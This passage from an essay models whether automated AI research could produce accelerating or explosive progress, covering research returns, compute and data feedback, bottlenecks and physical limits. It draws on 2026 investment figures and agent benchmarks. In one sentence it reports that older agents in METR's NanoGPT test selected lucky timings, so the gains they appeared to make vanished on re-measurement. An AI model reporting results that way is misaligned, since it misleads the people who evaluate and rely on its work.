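The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Regulators in the United States approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the decline comes from the problems, not the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a slow decline would become large.

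Jones's equation already includes this effect, since research productivity falls whenever θ is positive. Progress can still accelerate as productivity falls. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, ten doublings of efficiency cut the percentage gain per researcher about 100-fold, but the number of AI researchers rises about 1,000-fold, so progress is ten times faster than at the start. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold while chip capacity rose about three million-fold. If the chips had supplied their own researchers in proportion to their capacity, the workforce would have grown far more than the eighteen-fold needed to offset the fall in productivity. However, this comparison overstates the case for acceleration, because Bloom and colleagues counted all research spending, including equipment that a software-only loop would hold fixed.

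Thorstad makes a better argument in replying to another philosopher, David Chalmers, who cited Alan Turing to defend the idea that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines. Thorstad answers that a single success at the start of a field, when the easy discoveries remain, cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Estimates of r have the same limitation because they cover a few years or decades of progress. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one as AI approaches physical and computational limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

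A later fall in r would not quickly undo an acceleration. If r stayed at 1.5 while efficiency doubled ten times and then dropped to 0.7, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start when it began to slow. Efficiency would double almost eight more times before progress returned to its original pace. Thorstad's objection is therefore a strong argument against unlimited growth, but a weaker one against a burst of progress large enough to matter.

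### Whether Jones's equation is the right one

Jones tried to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose enormously. An earlier model by Paul Romer, with λ = 1 and θ = 0, implied that growth should have sped up. Jones concluded that ideas get harder to find. Rival "second-wave" models have a different explanation, in which a larger population invents more products and spreads its researchers over them. The number of researchers per product therefore stays the same, which keeps the growth rate constant.

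Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, worries that people who study the effects of AI rely too heavily on Jones's approach, partly because of accidents such as Jones's long-standing interest in AI. Bloom and colleagues tried to settle the dispute between Jones's approach and second-wave models by showing that research productivity falls even for individual products. But entrepreneurs may replace a product once it becomes too hard to improve, in which case falling productivity on each product is compatible with both theories.

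Trammell found that almost all of the second-wave models have a serious problem of their own. They imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by rapidly cutting its range of products and concentrating its researchers on the few that remain. The exception is a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, in which extra researchers on the same product soon add very little.

If Young's assumption holds in an extreme form, a given product can improve only so fast, however many researchers work on it. Full automation would then produce at most double-exponential growth, which is finite at every date. If instead the economy has wasted most of its research on needless variety, automated researchers could bring extremely fast growth by coordinating better, without becoming more numerous. Trammell finds this much less plausible. Trammell's best guess is that progress per researcher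 has fallen mostly because ideas are getting harder to find, so the rival theory mainly widens the range of outcomes in both directions.

A maximum rate of progress also conflicts with Jones's equation, in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test changes in sequence. AI research has similar constraints. Many calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from each other's results.

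Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once. The limit rises as tools for coordination and testing improve. With r at 1.5, the usual result holds if the limit rises at least in proportion to A. If it rises as A^0.8, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it rises as A^0.67, the growth rate stays constant, and if it rises more slowly than that, the growth rate falls. In this model, an r above one is still necessary for progress to accelerate, but no longer sufficient.

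Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so past data are of little use for estimating the limit. AI systems may also be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and proposes an experiment to help forecast one. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. They would record the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

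## Compute and data that grow with capability

Automated research could speed up progress even on a fixed stock of chips, but the stock can also grow. A more capable model earns more money, which its developer spends on chips and training data that help produce a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can operate within one company or across the whole economy. Within a company, revenue from better models already pays for more chips. Across the economy, AI would have to raise total output, which would then finance more investment.

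The earlier formula for p assumed that each input keeps pace with capability at every moment. But a developer builds up its stock of chips over years of purchases, so today's revenue affects how fast the stock grows and has little immediate effect on its size.

### Several stocks and one threshold

Suppose that efficiency rises in proportion to capability and that data stay fixed. With suitable units, capability and compute follow

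dI/dt = C^α · I^γ

dC/dt = I

where γ is below one. The second equation assumes that revenue is proportional to capability and that the developer spends all of it on chips.

Neither equation can be solved alone, because the speed of each quantity depends on the other. The elasticities therefore form a matrix, with a row for each speed and a column for each stock:

| | Effect of 1% more capability | Effect of 1% more compute |
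|---|---|---|
| Speed of capability gain, dI/dt | γ % | α % |
| Speed of compute growth, dC/dt | 1% | 0 |

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, raising compute by 1% and capability by 1.06% makes compute grow 1.06% faster and capability 1.13% faster. The percentage increase in each speed is about 1.06 times the percentage increase in its stock. This multiple is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. When it exceeds one, the speeds rise by a larger percentage than the stocks, so the percentage growth rates rise too. Davidson and colleagues show that a largest eigenvalue above one is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with any number of stocks.

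For the two-stock matrix, the largest eigenvalue Λ satisfies

Λ² = γΛ + α

It equals one when α + γ = 1 and exceeds one exactly when α + γ does. Osgood's test gives the same answer. Dividing the first growth equation by the second removes time:

dI/dC = C^α · I^(γ−1)

Integrating this shows that I^(2−γ) eventually rises in proportion to C^(1+α). Since dC/dt = I, compute follows

dC/dt ∝ C^((1+α)/(2−γ))

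The exponent is above one exactly when α + γ is, and compute and capability then reach infinity together.

If data accumulate in the same way, with dD/dt = I and an exponent of β in the capability equation, the condition becomes α + β + γ > 1. With the values used earlier, α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the sum without data is 0.9 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.93. Accumulating data raises the sum to 1.2 and the eigenvalue to 1.12.

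This is the same threshold as for inputs that are always proportional to capability, but the acceleration beyond it is weaker. Proportional inputs gave p = 1.2. Here compute and data eventually rise only as I^0.88, because most of the stock dates from years when revenue was lower, and the effective p is about 1.12. Each doubling of capability then takes 8% less time than the last, compared with 13% for p = 1.2. Chips also wear out, but a constant rate of depreciation delays the acceleration without moving the threshold.

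Adding the exponents works here because compute has no direct effect on its own growth. Suppose that the developer also earns money by renting out chips, so that 1% more compute makes the stock grow 0.3% faster at a given level of capability. The condition becomes

γ + α/(1 − 0.3) > 1

With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the left side is 1.07, so progress accelerates even though α + γ is still 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues use a matrix with five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, training compute, experiment compute, and compute for running AI researchers. Their condition requires five elasticities beyond those for the research loop, including how much economic output rises with capability. They have not yet estimated this condition, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

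### Automating research in several sectors

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to a network in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Growth becomes explosive when the share of research that AI has automated in each sector, divided by that sector's degree of diminishing returns, adds up to more than one across all sectors. The degree of diminishing returns is 1/r, the number of times cumulative research effort must double for the technology to double once.

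| Sector | Degree of diminishing returns | Contribution if fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 |
| Chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Chips show why the sum has this form. Suppose AI does 20% of chip research and the AI workforce grows by 1%. Total effort on chip research then rises by 0.2%. Dividing by 0.2 gives an eventual 1% improvement in chips, which lets the AI workforce grow by another 1%, so the loop sustains itself. General research contributes less directly, by raising economic output and so the number of chips the economy can afford.

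The threshold for chips alone is therefore 20% automation. If AI does the same share of software and chip research, the threshold is about 17%, because 0.17/1 + 0.17/0.2 = 1.02. Automation everywhere lowers it to 13% in the paper's calibration. The three research terms don't quite reach one at that level:

0.13/1 + 0.13/0.2 + 0.13/3.1 = 0.82

By themselves, they would require about 16%. Including the production of goods in "everywhere" closes most of the gap, because output then rises with the AI workforce and pays for more chips. This adds roughly another 0.13 and brings the threshold to just under 14%.

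The automated share measures how much research speeds up when the AI workforce grows. These percentages look low given that AI already writes much of the software at leading companies, but writing most of the code may affect research speed much less than the share of code suggests. The formula also assumes that extra AI work in automated tasks can make up for scarce human work in the others. When Davidson and colleagues relax this assumption, their result still holds if automation spreads fast enough.

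Their simulation, which reaches a singularity within six years, assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The sum of the research terms is

1/1 + 0.05/0.2 + 0.05/3.1 = 1.27

Software alone is exactly at the threshold, so the small amount of automation elsewhere is enough to push the sum above it. If r for software were 0.83, the estimate for chess engines, the sum would still be 1.10. The sum would be less than one if r for software were below about 0.73.

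The simulation assumes these levels of automation and does not predict when AI will reach them. Its result also depends heavily on chips, whose r of about 5 comes from the history of Moore's law. If r were half as large in the future, the threshold for chips alone would double to 40%. Even if r stays at about 5, the sum does not measure how long the loop takes, which can be years for chips.

### Machines that make more machines

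Investment can also accelerate growth through the ordinary accumulation of capital. In today's economy, 1% more machines and buildings raises output by about a third of a per cent, because people and land don't increase with them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, examine what happens when machines can do all human work. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income at present. If their share were 5% after full automation, 1% more capital would raise output by 0.95%, and the stock of capital K would follow

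dK/dt ∝ B · K^0.95

where B is the general level of technology. Technology growth of 1% a year would then support long-run output growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's exponent is one third. Growth would still be exponential, though, as long as B grew at a steady rate for outside reasons.

If machines also do the research, B depends on K, and the analysis again requires a matrix. If research effort in Jones's equation is proportional to K, the largest eigenvalue exceeds one when the return to research, r, is greater than one minus capital's exponent. For general research, r is 1/3.1, or 0.32. This is below the 0.67 needed while people still do most of the work of production, but well above the 0.05 needed once machines do most of it. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough without automating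 production.

Households might also save less as they get richer, which would leave less money for machines. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about saving, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent superexponential growth if there is no fixed resource such as land. The main doubt is whether machines can do all the work needed to make more machines, including mining, construction and repair.

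### Human text and model-generated data

It is easier to buy more chips than to buy new human writing. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate accounts for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected models to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032.

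That forecast depends on how developers use their compute. A training run that split compute optimally between model size and data would need about 5 × 10^28 operations to use the whole stock. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, one five-hundredth as many. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens (6% of the stock) at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 58 trillion (19%) at 200. Public text as a whole may therefore last longer than the forecast suggests, even if the best of it runs out sooner.

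In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock about fivefold because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and papers. They raised it by a further factor of two to five because models can learn from repeated text. Both changes came from better methods for using existing text. The amount that people write barely depends on how capable AI is, so v, the response of data to capability, is close to zero for human-written text.

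Synthetic data could respond much more strongly, because a developer can use compute to generate as much text as it likes. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling (2026)* describes a method that trains a model to produce new text from human sources, rewarding text that is faithful to its source and helps the particular model learning from it. Keeping the generated text grounded in the source proved essential.

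This requirement limits how much the method can contribute to the feedback loop. A rewritten article may be easier to learn from than the original, but it contains no new facts about the world. A better model might get more out of the same library, but the gains would shrink once it had explained most of the contents well. The benefit is therefore better data quality, which belongs in A. *The Economics of AI Training Data (2025)* similarly describes synthetic data as a partial substitute that cannot replace varied real-world data on rare cases and new fields.

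Tasks with checkable answers are the clearest case in which the amount of training data, D, rises with capability. A reinforcement-learning environment gives a model a task, a place to attempt it and an automatic way to score the result. When a model writes a program that passes its tests, the developer gains a worked example that no person wrote, and the test result adds information that the model did not have. More compute allows more attempts, and a better model can solve harder problems and help design new ones.

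*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that recent major capability gains came from using more compute for reinforcement learning. This observation doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of new environments. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning and almost nothing about their spending on data. Nobody outside the companies can therefore estimate β or v for this kind of data.

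Environments also become less useful as a model improves. A model that always succeeds at a task learns little from attempting it again, so new tasks have to keep getting harder. Automatic scoring is easiest in mathematics and programming. That may be enough to speed up AI research, much of which is programming, while abilities that are hard to score improve more slowly.

### Data from economic activity

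Companies also produce data whenever they do business. A fleet of self-driving cars records more traffic the more it drives, and a law firm builds up a file on every case. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the data for each task equal its initial stock plus everything produced since. Human workers generate these data too, so their work helps train the systems that replace them.

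For a single automated task with K machines, output is D^η · K, where η is between zero and one, and data follow

dD/dt = D^η · K

If the number of machines is fixed, the exponent is below one and there is no singularity. In the full model with many tasks, automation can be fast at first but slows later. Whenever the economy is heading for full automation, the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time, so people keep doing some of the work for a long time.

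The result changes completely when output also pays for machines. If a constant share of output goes to investment, K eventually rises in proportion to D. The equation becomes

dD/dt ∝ D^(1+η)

and the exponent exceeds one for any positive η. Farboodi and colleagues prove a growth explosion in finite time for their full model, even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly.

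Very weak returns to data are enough for explosive growth because automated production is already at the threshold without them. If output is proportional to K, machines that build more machines give exponential growth, and any positive return to data pushes the exponent above one. If a fixed resource receives 5% of income, η must exceed about 0.05. Farboodi and colleagues base η on scaling laws for loss by assuming that productivity rises as the loss falls, which they call a substantial assumption. If productivity were one divided by the excess loss, the corrected Chinchilla fit would suggest an η of about 0.37. The explosion therefore depends much less on the exact data exponent than on the assumption that machines can eventually do every task.

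It also depends on developers being able to use the data that the economy produces. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because rival companies hold the messages. Business records raise similar difficulties. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, developers often have to pay doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Farboodi and colleagues expect this problem to fade once AI can do a task well enough to learn from regular use.

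Data may also accumulate where they are least needed. When one task can easily replace another, production in the model shifts towards tasks with plenty of data, which then gain even more. As a result, some tasks may never be automated. This does not happen in the model if data from each task help with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks. Researchers still disagree about how far AI systems transfer what they learn between fields.

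### Money, chips and power in late 2026

Spending on compute is growing very fast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026, about 2.9 times their 2024 total, which is average growth of about 71% a year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies will invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would be growth of at most about 60%. A self-sustaining acceleration in investment would require the percentage growth rate to rise.

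The companies are also running short of cash from their own businesses. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. In July, the rating agency Moody's warned that investment plans could threaten credit quality at six companies with about $460 billion of direct debt, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

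This investment is weak evidence about how strongly compute responds to capability. Much of the money comes from advertising, retail and borrowing, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers rely mainly on outside investors. The developers' budgets therefore depend on how much investors expect AI to earn. Optimism can make the loop look strong before the revenue exists, and a loss of confidence could cut investment while models are still improving. The economy-wide loop is even harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

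Supply limits the growth of compute, as money does. Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, and its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, was short of capacity in the third quarter. The shortage affected both its newest production lines and its advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit.

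TSMC plans to more than double its packaging capacity, from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. But the equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six, and newer chips take several times longer to test. Samsung also expects the memory shortage to worsen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*.

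Shortages weaken the loop because some of the extra money only raises prices. Suppose developers double their spending and this raises chip prices by 20%. They get 1.67 times as many chips, so the elasticity of chip purchases with respect to spending is 0.74. In the two-stock example with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the sum then falls from 1.1 to 0.94, and the model no longer produces a singularity. New factories could bring the sum back to 1.1 after a few years.

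Data centres also need sites and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 12% of what the four largest investors plan to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition has so far removed only a modest part of the planned growth.

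Developers have partly made up for limited chip supplies by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer could do better by starting later with newer chips and methods. On the current trend, leading runs would reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute that had been growing fourfold a year would grow about 2.9-fold, unless developers used more chips for each run.

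## Bottlenecks and physical limits that lower the exponents

When chips, electricity or training time run short, the marginal gain relation implies that better algorithms can fully make up for the shortage. Suppose the exponents are α = 0.4 for compute and γ = 0.5 for efficiency. If compute halves, progress slows by 24%, and a 1.74-fold rise in efficiency restores the old speed. If compute falls to a millionth, efficiency has to rise about 63,000-fold to restore it. Any formula that multiplies inputs with constant exponents allows this trade at every scale, but no algorithm would let a developer train a leading model on a phone.

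*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses such a formula for research in general. It combines cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment, and gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A thousandfold increase in AI researchers would raise research effort 126-fold, even if physical labour and equipment stayed fixed.

### How an exponent falls towards zero

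Economists allow for bottlenecks with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Let S be research labour, human or artificial, and E the compute available for experiments. Research effort is

R = [w · S^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where w is the weight on labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the function becomes S^w · E^(1−w), the familiar form with constant exponents. At σ = 0.5 it simplifies to

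R = 1 / (w/S + (1−w)/E)

R cannot exceed E/(1−w), however large S becomes. The table holds experimental compute at 1, sets w to 0.7 and raises labour. The exponent is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%.

| Labour | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Exponent | Effort, σ = 1 | Exponent | Effort, σ = 2 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 5.0 | 0.70 | 6.3 | 0.88 |
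| 100 | 3.26 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.70 | 53 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 3.33 | 0.002 | 126 | 0.70 | 503 | 0.99 |

All three cases start with the same exponent, so we could not distinguish them by measuring it today. Any σ below one limits effort, but the limit may be very high. It is 3.3 times the starting level at σ = 0.5, about 120 times at σ = 0.8 and about 50,000 times at σ = 0.9.

In Jones's equation with AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates as long as labour's exponent in this function exceeds 1/r, where r is the return to research. With σ at 0.5, the acceleration ends once AI labour has grown by 17% if r is 1.5, or 4.7-fold if r is 3. Progress then continues at a falling percentage rate.

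At σ = 1, labour's exponent stays at 0.7, so r has to exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. Only one of the central estimates of r given earlier is that high, the 1.89 for language models. When σ is above one, labour's exponent rises towards one and the usual condition, r > 1, is enough. When σ is below one, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one easier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes this as fairly implausible, because if it did happen, a constant team of human researchers could also produce an explosion.

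### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for experiments among the strongest objections to runaway progress on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from how companies responded as compute became far cheaper relative to salaries. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is near zero, the ratio barely changes.

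Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When they treated all research compute as one input, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that labour can replace compute rather easily. But a developer learns most from experiments close to the size of its best models, and those become more expensive as the models grow. When they instead counted how many such experiments a company could afford, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

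The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, but the estimate near zero is supposed to measure how that number responds to prices. The estimate of 2.58 is also insecure, because it falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold and so have opposite implications for this question.

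In *Athanor* (2026), AI agents spent four days improving models after their initial training. They waited for jobs to finish during 87% of their working time and reasoned during 3.6% of it. Even if they had reasoned instantly, they would have finished the same experiments only about 4% sooner. Renting GPUs for the experiments cost $10,800, while running the agents cost $1,074.

They might not have needed the same experiments, though. A researcher with better judgement learns more from each experiment, which has an effect like multiplying experimental compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted their results, while the same separate agent wrote the code in every run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched human experts with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15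 to 4.37).

A low σ matters less if this multiplier keeps rising with capability, because the scarce input then effectively grows too. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, the probability of a singularity driven by research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that the trend continues and that eight problems with quick feedback represent research at leading companies. The best scores that models reached, regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

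### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Tadepalli applies the same function to the tasks that make up AI research. People do some tasks, AI systems do the rest, and the tasks complement each other with a σ of 0.61. If only people can do a share h of them, then even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above

(output of the human researchers alone) / h^(1/(1−σ))

If a tenth of the tasks are left to people, the ceiling on output is about 370 times what they could produce alone. If the tasks were perfect complements, it would be ten times. Efficiency gains add AI labour without raising the ceiling, while capability gains raise it by reducing h, the share of tasks left to people.

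Capability gains are not enough without efficiency gains, because a fixed stock of chips supplies a fixed amount of AI labour, and automating more tasks spreads that labour more thinly. If the chips can do the work of 10,000 people and the company employs 1,000, research output never exceeds that of 11,000 people. So both of Tadepalli's returns have to exceed one. The efficiency return applies to AI labour, and the capability return applies to the ceiling.

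The efficiency return of 1.07 is yearly efficiency growth of 0.92, on a logarithmic scale, divided by research staff growth of 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four sources that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to falling prices for running models of a given ability, which alone would give a return of 1.36. Algorithmic progress that does not depend on scale gets a sixth of the weight and would give only 0.10. The 0.10 is based on training efficiency, whereas the model's input should be the efficiency of running AI systems, but it still shows how much the return depends on whether past gains would continue without more compute.

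The capability return comes from METR's time horizons:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Horizons grow at a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year, and software accounts for 46% of that. Multiplying software's share of the growth by 1.31, which describes how quickly long tasks become rare, and dividing by both 0.39 (1 − σ) and 0.86 (again the growth in staff) gives 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Even with perfect complements (σ = 0), the other central values would give 1.35, which is still above one.

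| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one | 49% |
| Only the capability return above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

The capability return exceeds one in 85% of simulations and the efficiency return in 56%, so looking at either alone makes an explosion seem more likely than it is in the model. Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, the growth of research staff accounts for 11%, and no other input accounts for more than 2%. Much of the rest depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs.

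The 2% for σ doesn't measure how much bottlenecks matter overall, because Tadepalli's σ describes substitution between research tasks. The model includes compute for running AI researchers but omits compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Adding experimental compute as a third necessary input could only lower the 49%. However, the model may also understate the chances, because it leaves out the full automation of research and counts better-than-human judgement only as more efficiency on a task.

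### Growth spurts

AI systems will probably improve some parts of model development much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. Overall efficiency A then depends on the efficiency of each process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This is the substitution function again, with σ = 0.5. Suppose AI improves only A₂, which at first accounts for 90% of the cost. In the table, A₂ improves twofold in the first year, fourfold in the second, eightfold in the third, and so on.

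| Year | Total gain in A₂ | Total gain in A | Growth of A during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 2 | 8× | 4.7× | 2.6× |
| 3 | 64× | 8.8× | 1.9× |
| 4 | 1,024× | 9.9× | 1.1× |
| 5 | 32,768× | 10× | 1.01× |

Overall efficiency improves faster in the second year but has almost stopped improving by the fifth, even though A₂ is improving faster than ever. The untouched process accounts for a tenth of the original total cost, so the overall gain can never exceed tenfold. If AI had worked on a process that made up half the cost, the limit would have been twofold and overall improvement would not have accelerated even in the second year.

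Someone who measured the feedback during the first two years would correctly find that progress was speeding up. But the condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold for a while and then fail, because each further gain in A₂ contributes less to A. Progress could speed up again if AI systems became able to improve A₁ as well.

Some processes also have their own limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where results are cheap to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least with new network designs, which may be expensive to test. Evidence from cheap tests could therefore exaggerate how long an acceleration will last.

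### The budget at which people become cheaper

METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon as a measure of how soon the returns to AI research labour diminish. An agent's horizon is the budget, including the cost of experiments, at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. The agent achieves more than people would on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT contest. Each 1% of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 of human work, an estimate based partly on two frequent contributors, who put it at about 16 hours at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents the record program of March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on six runs. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At the human price, $3,000 buys a gain of only about 1.2%, or one second of training time.

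The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had only selected lucky timings, so their apparent progress disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and about 70% of those met the standards of the contest's maintainer.

An agent that beats people on a budget of $1,000 will not necessarily beat them on $10,000 if it is run ten times. METR compares this to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly, and a second agent of the same kind finds them bare. People can reach higher, so their returns take longer to fall. More copies of the same agent then add little, as in the column for σ = 0.5, and only a more capable agent can reach new branches.

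Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup let the agents run them wastefully. METR judges that a cheaper setup would not change the horizons much. The contest also tests agents working alone, and people working with agents might do better than either would separately.

How soon returns flatten depends on the kind of work. *Infrathon* (2026) set agents to speed up the software that AI systems run on. When the agents worked on individual modules, the median run reached 90% of its final score after 11.5% of the time budget, compared with 40.8% when they worked on whole systems. On whole systems, one long run also beat several short ones in every comparison, so the agents were still building on earlier results instead of finding the same easy gains again.

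Newer models have moved the limit. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per run. An agent that stays ahead at every budget no longer has an expenditure horizon. If this held across frontier AI research, METR would regard it as automation by many definitions. But each of those runs had only 40 hours on a single GPU, which would cost about $140 at the price *Athanor* reports. Agents have long compared best with people on small budgets, and the test does not show how well they would do with a large one.

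### Energy, bandwidth and the cost of erasing a bit

Jafari and colleagues look for limits that would hold whatever AI systems discover. One such limit comes from thermodynamics. Erasing a bit of information takes at least k_B · T · ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A data centre's power supply therefore limits how many bits it can erase per second. A site that draws one gigawatt has 360 megawatts for useful switching if 90% of the power gets past the transformers, a fifth of that goes to cooling and half of the remainder does the switching. At the minimum energy per erasure, that is enough to erase about 10²⁹ bits a second. Real chips are far less efficient. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip uses about 240 million times that minimum for each arithmetic operation. An operation erases many bits, so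 the true gap is smaller, but hardware could still become much more efficient before reaching this limit.

Bandwidth can run out much sooner. A chip cannot process data faster than memory delivers them, and a cluster cannot train faster than its network passes results between chips. Jafari and colleagues take the lowest of the rates that power, memory and data transfer allow and call it φ. Taking the lowest amounts to setting σ to zero, so extra power achieves nothing while memory is the bottleneck. The limit on progress becomes

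dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) · φ(t)

where Φ(I) describes how much capability a system gains from a given amount of processing when its capability is already I.

Under their theorem, capability cannot become infinite in finite time if φ is bounded and Osgood's integral for Φ is infinite. The second condition is essential. Suppose the site always runs at its limit, which turns the inequality into an equality, and Φ(I) = I^q. With φ constant at 0.5 a year and capability starting at 1, this is the power-law equation solved earlier, so capability stays finite if q is at most one. If q is 1.2, capability becomes infinite in year ten, even though the site's power draw never increases. Halving the power would only delay this until year 20.

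A power cap rules out a singularity only if the capability gained per unit of computation does not rise too fast. For a power law, that means no faster than in proportion to capability. Better algorithms raise this quantity. Jafari and colleagues convert bits into capability with a fixed factor, so any algorithmic progress has to enter through Φ. The theorem cannot exclude an explosion in software, which depends on whether efficiency can rise fast enough on a fixed stock of chips. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, AI researchers on constant hardware reached infinity in 4.9 years. Excluding that outcome requires a limit on efficiency as well as on power.

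### How far algorithms could still improve

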